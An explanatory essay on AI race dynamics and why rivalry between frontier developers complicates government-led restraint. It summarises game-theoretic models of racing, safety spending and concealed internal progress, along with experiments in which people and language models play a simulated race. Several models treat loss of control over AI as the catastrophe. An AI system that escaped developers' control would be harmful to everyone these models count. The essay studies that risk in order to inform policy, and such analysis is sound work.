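# Why competition between private AI developers complicates government-led restraint

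## Who builds frontier AI, and what it means for a government to restrain it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A handful of competing private companies train them, and the largest spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power. A government that wants to slow the technology's progress or keep a particular model off the market therefore has to act through these companies. Each company falls behind its rivals if it slows down alone, and each knows more about its own systems than any official does.

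Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and universities working alone produced one. Researchers select the models on that list by hand, and many of them are not frontier models.

### The companies

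Five American-owned developers matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, a division of Google, makes Gemini. Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which owns Instagram, and SpaceXAI (until recently xAI) belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also train large models and often publish them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

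The field is narrower at the very top, and the order changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Without its new model, Anthropic would have fallen from first place to third in three weeks, a short time for a safety review.

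On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader in October, compared with 3 points earlier. Some of the widening may come from the change in the test, because Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index around more private questions. *Leading AI companies*, a running set of data summaries from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months. A lag that short limits how long restricting only the leading companies could keep a capability from becoming widely available.

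American and Chinese AI developers differ more in revenue than in test scores. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much.

### Chips, data centres and money

Computing power, or "compute", is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The estimates below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

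| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Range | Where the computing power comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own fleet, plus some rented |
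| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |

These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers and other uses, such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chip supply is more concentrated still. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so the most concentrated stage of the supply chain is outside the United States.

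Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expected the big technology companies to tighten their hold on the market because they control computing power, data, access to models and the channels through which products reach customers. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it owns very little hardware and led the index in November 2026. But it relied on its competitors' chips and a good deal of their money. When it went public that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Neither stake carries a vote, and the seven co-founders keep control through one special share. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, and sell competing models. Anthropic also rents a data centre from SpaceXAI, another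 competitor.

Spending on AI has grown very fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Those totals cover each whole company, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

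Much of this money is promised years ahead. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, both "regardless of actual usage." *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's required filing before selling shares, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Lenders have a stake too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic building programme. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending for the chips, the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres.

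The fixed commitments may matter more for restraint than the totals. A developer that slowed down would have to keep paying for chips it wasn't using to get ahead, with money from customers who could buy a rival's newer model instead.

### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology, but the government started from a very different position with it. The United States built the first bombs through a military programme, the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private firms ran some of those plants as contractors and had no bombs of their own to sell. When President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in 1958, the order went to laboratories and test sites that the government already owned and funded.

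A government that restrained its nuclear weapons programme was restraining itself. Nuclear states still raced each other, and their suspension of testing ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed. With frontier AI, a government decides on restraint, but private developers have to practise it and bear the cost, and they have shareholders, creditors and competitors to consider.

The comparison is also weaker on technical grounds. Just Security's essay raises the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for promises not to build weapons. But nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas "AI" covers a very wide and loosely defined range of things. International bodies also have little room for companies as direct participants, which is a problem when companies are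 the main actors. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the hardware. An inspector can count the racks in a data centre, but it is harder to find out what the chips are computing.

### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint here means any limit on training, internal use, release or speed of improvement that a developer would not have chosen by itself. Companies often hold products back for their own reasons, and that does not count as restraint. For example, Corrigan recounts that the telephone monopoly AT&T invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear that it would hurt the existing business.

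A limit on training stops a developer from making a model. A law could, for example, require a regulator's approval for any training run above a set amount of computation. Such a rule would cover the large final run but might miss much of the work that leads up to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. It also estimates that in 2024 most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

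A limit on internal use applies to an internal model, one that a developer has trained and may be using itself but has not released. For example, a rule might bar developers from using a new model in their own research until an outside assessor has tested it. Such limits matter more than they used to, because a model can affect the competition between developers before its release. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, was recently doubling about every month.

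Limits on release are the most familiar kind of restraint. A government might order a company to keep a finished model off the market for a month while government testers check whether it helps people break into computer networks. Compliance is easy to check because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. But the developer could still use the model internally during that month.

A government could also pace AI development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025; a pacing rule might allow each developer no more than a doubling each year. This would slow progress by an uncertain amount because, as Epoch AI points out, a company with a fixed stock of chips can still do research and train better models on them. Limiting progress directly would require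 an agreed way to measure how capable a model is, including models that only the developer has seen.

### Why developers don't just slow down

Several of the people running these companies say they worry about the dangers, but two ordinary problems make it hard for the companies to restrain themselves without a government.

The first is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A driver who speeds through a village accepts some risk to get home sooner, but the people on the pavement also bear risk and get nothing for it. A driver who weighs only the personal gain against the personal risk will drive faster than the village would like, even without wishing anyone harm. Similarly, a developer that cuts short its safety tests gets the whole benefit of the earlier release, while much of the possible damage would fall on other people.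 The risk to those other people is the hazard externality.

The commitment problem would arise even among developers who cared a great deal about the public. Two shop owners on the same street may both want to close on Sundays, and each would do so if the other did. But if only one shop opens, it takes the whole day's trade, so each owner has reason to doubt the other's promise to close. A law that closes every shop on Sundays gives both owners what they wanted. The equivalent in AI is a limit that binds every developer at once.

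Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access) whatever its rivals do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does too. The filing alone doesn't show whether this is an honest account of the commitment problem or a convenient excuse. Either way, a government that wants slower progress can't expect to get it by persuading one company.

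### Willing, informed and able

A government's attempt to restrain AI developers can fail for lack of will, knowledge or means, and competition affects each differently. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that even governments that want to constrain developers lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to judge private models independently or to force companies to disclose what they know.

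Competition makes a government less willing to limit its own country's AI companies, because doing so seems to help their rivals abroad. According to a Just Security essay, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

To restrain AI, a government must know what needs limiting, and when. Competition rewards secrecy, because anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Officials could in principle find out more for themselves, but their budgets are far smaller than the developers'. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which is about what Anthropic now spends on computing in a day or two.

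Ability means having the legal power and practical means to enforce a limit. Competition makes this harder, because a limit that covers only some developers sends customers and investment to the others. The industry's concentration helps, because a regulator can keep track of five large developers and five large owners of chips, though this doesn't settle whether a race between fewer developers is safer. But these companies depend closely on one another, which complicates restraint. An order that stopped Anthropic's training for six months would leave Anthropic owing Google and Amazon for the chips, reduce the fees both earn from reselling Claude, and lower the value of their shares in Anthropic. It would also give Google's own Gemini six months to pull ahead.

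## How a race between developers raises speed and risk

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, are competing for a market worth 100 to whichever leads it. Each firm can go slowly or race. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of leading, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each firm that races adds 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a firm that races alone takes the lead nine times out of ten. The table shows each firm's expected earnings based on these invented numbers.

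| | B goes slowly | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes slowly** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| **A races** | A 63, B 7 | A 25, B 25 |

If B goes slowly, A expects 45 from going slowly too and 63 from racing. If B races, A expects 7 from going slowly and 25 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race, and each expects 25 instead of the 45 it could have expected if both had gone slowly. The chance of catastrophe is 50% instead of 10%.

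When A starts racing while B stays slow, A gains 18 and B loses 38. B loses because A takes its market and makes a catastrophe more likely. B's loss from the added risk of catastrophe is part of the hazard externality, as are the public's losses, which the table leaves out.

Firm A races mainly because going faster improves its chance of leading the market. If a coin toss decided who led, regardless of speed, A would expect a payoff of only 35 from racing against a slow rival, so it would go slowly.

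A common rule for all developers removes the two outcomes in which only one firm races. Each firm then gets 45 if both go slow or 25 if both race, so both prefer to go slow. The rule needs a penalty because a firm still gains by racing when its rival goes slow. In this example, a fine of just over 18 is enough to deter a firm that is certain to be caught, whatever the other firm does. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that race, the fine has to be more than 36.

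### The first formal model

The numbers in a payoff table are assumed. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out how the danger depends on the number of competitors, the size of the prize and what the competitors know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started this work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), long before there was a commercial race.

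In one model of this race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

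In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, that probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. For two teams, halving the enmity reduces it to zero. Doubling µ does too, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill.

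Less obviously, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, since a team far ahead can be careful and still win. If the lead is small, a runner-up can overtake a cautious leader by taking slightly fewer precautions, so the leader cuts its own precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the risk.

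When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. Still, today's race resembles the close one, because a few benchmark points separate the leading developers and anyone can look up the ranking.

In this very simple model, each team chooses once, the winner takes everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in second place with poor precautions is therefore harmless, which seems unlikely in reality.

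### How a developer chooses its speed

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops the last of these assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake.

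Each developer chooses its research share, the fraction of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Because computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

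The danger comes from running powerful models, which carries some risk every month, and from training stronger ones, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge lowers both risks and builds up with time. Slowing down therefore prolongs exposure, but developers reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. With Gan's numbers, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months of takeoff, so having more safety knowledge by then matters a lot.

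The prize is commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning it but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch later. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff, and the developers share the other half regardless of who wins.

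Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month". Under a common rule, all three developers finish a month later and one of them still wins the prize. The only cost is waiting longer for the money, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. Another month of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces cumulative hazard by at least that much.

A developer deciding alone faces a different sum. It counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, and a month's delay also costs it some of its chance at the prize. With *N* developers, it accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

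*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

The following table gives the outcomes. In the "no contest" row, a lottery decides who gets the prize. In the row below it, developers still compete for the prize, but each must count all of the hazard its own research adds.

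| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest accounts for an average of 65% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule, but its share depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of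 the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the gain in its chance of winning.

### What the numbers can support

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as an illustrative scenario. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and sets κ to produce that share. The first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it under the model.

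Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain. The contest also matters less. It accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

At still lower probabilities, below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push them beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, which is below that limit. The surveys don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so the right input may be higher. But someone who accepts the survey figures can't use Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes.

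The calibration also fails if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because each month then carries so much danger that rushing avoids more exposure than before. If κ stays at its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race as fast as the model allows. These results all depend on safety research making good use of the extra time. If it produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

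The common rule in the table is also close to a complete stop, since it holds the research share to 0.06% for nearly six years. A government that could delay takeoff by only a year would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%, which is still very high. Gan's common rule is not the best policy for society either, because it maximizes the developers' joint profits and ignores both what customers gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

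What I would expect to survive a change in the numbers is the comparison between the two decisions.

 A developer deciding alone counts less of the danger and more of the gain than the group would, whatever the exact size of either.

### Slowing down alone, spending more on safety, and publishing everything

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06% while the others remain free to choose, the other two reduce their shares from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint does only slightly better in proportion. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%. If all three did so, it would fall to 52%, so one developer acting alone achieves 30% of that reduction.

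Rivals don't always slow down in response, either. Gan finds that, for small changes in an even race, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the business each developer keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. In another 2026 model, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, high risk rules out perpetual racing, which leaves more room for restraint without a law.

A government might prefer to require more safety research without limiting speed. In Gan's model this helps, but developers undo some of the benefit. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the research share rises from 50% to 75%, because each month of delay now removes less danger. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% if the same safety spending were combined with a common rule on speed. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September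 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

Complete openness works much better in the model. If every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead, so there is no contest. The hazard externality also disappears, because a developer that speeds up research brings forward everyone's arrival as well as everyone's danger, and no longer gets a private benefit from creating a shared danger. Combined research falls to its level under the common rule, without any limit on speed.

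This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because the effect depends on what the developers learn. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has reason to hurry, but developers who have all of each other's methods have no lead to defend. A government that made developers disclose how capable their models are, but let them keep their methods secret, could therefore make the race more dangerous without gaining the benefit of shared methods.

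Real openness falls well short of Gan's ideal. If developers publish after a delay, each one has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the race. They can also keep some research private. Releasing the weights of a finished AI model, as several Chinese companies do, is different from publishing research as it happens. Foreign competitors could also read published findings, but Gan's model leaves them out. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model doesn't count the harm that criminals or hostile states might do with published methods.

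### People and language models in a simulated race

All of this assumes that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player took the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy".

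In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

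At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn about 59 units on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 61 if the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But even in the 90% group, a player could beat an opponent who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, at a 10% risk of losing everything.

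People chose Unsafe play about as often when the maximum risk was 90% (56.4%) as when it was 60% (55.8%), although the experimenters had predicted safer play at 90%. In a condition added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the rate was 64.0%. Results from a separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's willingness to take risks, didn't predict behaviour in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han's more interesting results came from analyses they had not planned in advance. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round, which roughly doubled the odds. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant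 in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its patterns of play differed. Most models stuck to a few of the eleven patterns the analysis identified, while all eleven appeared among people.

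These choices probably don't reflect any understanding of a race. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth, smaller model on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model to play a company whose executive liked risk, rather than one whose executive avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

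The follow-up also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures can't show whether having more competitors by itself makes a race more dangerous.

The human experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. It is much weaker evidence about companies. The players were strangers with a few pounds at stake and about 20 minutes to spend, while a developer has a board, investors, regulators and a reputation. The players could also see all of each other's moves. Recklessness could set back only the player who took the risk, so the game contains no hazard externality and can't show whether people would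 be more or less careful if the danger fell on others.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

A government might try to reduce the number of competitors by allowing mergers or making it harder for new firms to enter. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this would lower the risk of catastrophe in their model. Firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the risk rises. The assumption of a fixed total is fairly realistic for an industry whose developers rent chips from the same few owners.

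The model also has a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI no longer has a positive expected value for them, but a negative one. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, though their behavior is equally consistent with not believing their own warnings.

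Limits on computing power affect risk differently depending on how many firms are competing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With many firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few firms it makes AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are few firms. Whether five leading American developers count as few or many depends on how dangerous AGI is, which people disagree about.

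Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers, but assumes that each has its own computing power, so a new entrant adds to the total. With two racing developers, the research share is 11% and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, these rise to 50% and 75%. With four, the research share reaches the model's upper limit of 95%, and the probability of catastrophe is 81%. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If each developer does bring its own hazard, developers may slow down somewhat in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

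In Gan's main scenario, going from three developers to two lowers risk by 22 percentage points, and a common rule lowers it by 69. Merging all the developers into one would match the common rule, since a single developer has nobody to race and bears all of the industry's hazard itself. This works only if no foreign developer is close behind. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, more teams can mean less danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

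Corrigan, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for having more developers. When a few companies build similar models in similar ways, they form what Corrigan calls a "digital monoculture", with the same weaknesses and blind spots. The danger of too many organizations depending on one supplier was clear in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. Concentration also leaves a country open to surprise by foreign competitors. Detroit's three big carmakers were unprepared for small, fuel-efficient Japanese cars in the 1970s, and American AI companies were caught off guard by the cheaper methods of China's DeepSeek.

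These arguments concern innovation and national security, and Corrigan doesn't try to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The two sides differ partly because they want different things. Corrigan values competition because it can make companies innovate faster, although too much can slow innovation. In the race models, faster innovation is the danger.

The point about monoculture is harder to dismiss, because none of the race models allows for several developers sharing a blind spot, or for one developer noticing a flaw that another has missed. If developers often notice each other's flaws, a second or third developer could make the industry safer in a way that the models can't represent. But much of the resilience that Corrigan wants doesn't require more companies at the frontier. A hospital that wants a backup supplier can use a year-old model, and many firms could compete to provide one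 even if only a few were allowed to train the most capable systems.

Fewer developers could also be harder for a government to control. Corrigan notes that consolidation among defence contractors has weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position because it has fewer alternatives. A government that depended on one or two AI companies for its own work could likewise have less leverage to make them slow down.

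## When competing developers slow down without a law

In most formal models of an AI race, a developer chooses its speed once and can't respond to its rivals. Real developers watch each other and can change speed at any time. A company that cares only about profit might therefore hold back in the hope that its rival will too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that hope is enough to keep two firms at a safe pace without government intervention.

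### Two firms and a safety threshold

In their model, each firm can pause (speed 0), race (speed 1) or choose any speed in between, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady speed *g*, slower than racing, and sets a rising threshold for safe capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a hazard rate λ. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

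A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, there are three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
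- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed (*g* = 0.5), the net growth rate from joint progress (α − β) is 10% a year, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 5% a year and are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 10% a year, but they risk losing everything at a rate of λ a year, so the profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) times current annual profit. The two values are equal when λ is 0.05, and both firms would be better off pacing if λ were higher.

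The upper limit depends on α itself. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, it is 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.08, racing leaves both firms with almost a quarter less than they could have had, yet it can continue indefinitely. If both firms slow down, each gives up 5 points of annual growth to avoid 8 points of hazard, which is worthwhile. A leader that expects its rival to race regardless would give up 10 points of growth for the same 8 points of safety, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. A firm that is level with its rival gains no safety by slowing down alone, because the rival's models then create the danger. If it slowed to the safe pace permanently while the rival raced, the value of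 its profits would fall from 7.7 to 4.3.

A leader that tries slowing down can also lose very little if its rival doesn't follow. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival won't slow down. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so racing is still the better choice against such a rival.

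In the middle region, a government has a fairly easy job. Both firms want to pace and need only a reason to expect the same of each other, which a common rule would give them. Below the lower limit, the government would have to enforce the rule against both firms' wishes. Even there, at a hazard of 0.04, two racing firms have about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. They still prefer racing because they weigh only their own profits. If they also counted the public's losses, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

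When two level firms are already above the threshold, stopping doesn't remove the danger until safety knowledge catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, firms that have raced for more than about 2.3 years past the threshold do better to keep going, because if they stopped, they would stay in danger for as long as they had raced past it. Faster safety research favors pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and pacing becomes the only stable outcome of the two at a hazard of 0.08. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers respond to required safety spending by speeding up.

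### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them, so rivals no longer see each other's capability immediately. Each firm then paces because it expects its rival to race forever if it catches the firm racing. But a firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

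How long firms can hide their progress before pacing breaks down depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.06, pacing holds if firms can hide their progress for no more than about two years. The limit is one year at 0.055 and about ten weeks at 0.051. Above 0.10, pacing holds however long firms can hide their progress, because racing is a bad idea even against a rival who never finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators from METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

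This version of the model assumes that AI systems are harmless until they are deployed. But several of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing unreleased systems. If undeployed systems are dangerous too, a cheating firm bears some of the risk earlier, which might discourage it from cheating, but its rival also faces a danger it can't see.

The number of firms is probably the larger difference between the model and the industry. The model has two, so each has to expect restraint from only one rival, whereas OpenAI would have to expect it from four American rivals and several Chinese ones. The firms in the model also agree on how dangerous AI is. If one company's executives think the hazard is 0.02 and another's think it is 0.12, the first company will want to race even if the second is right.

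### Customers who pay for safety

Customers can give developers a reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot saves an agency money, but it might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. Agencies will therefore pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents, so the developer has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it when something goes wrong.

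The developer may still invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each, making it worthwhile for the industry as a whole. If the developer's bargaining power lets it capture only 40% of the savings through higher fees, it would spend $6 million to earn $4 million. The agencies would gain by paying for the work together, but each one bargains over its own fee, so they don't raise the money.

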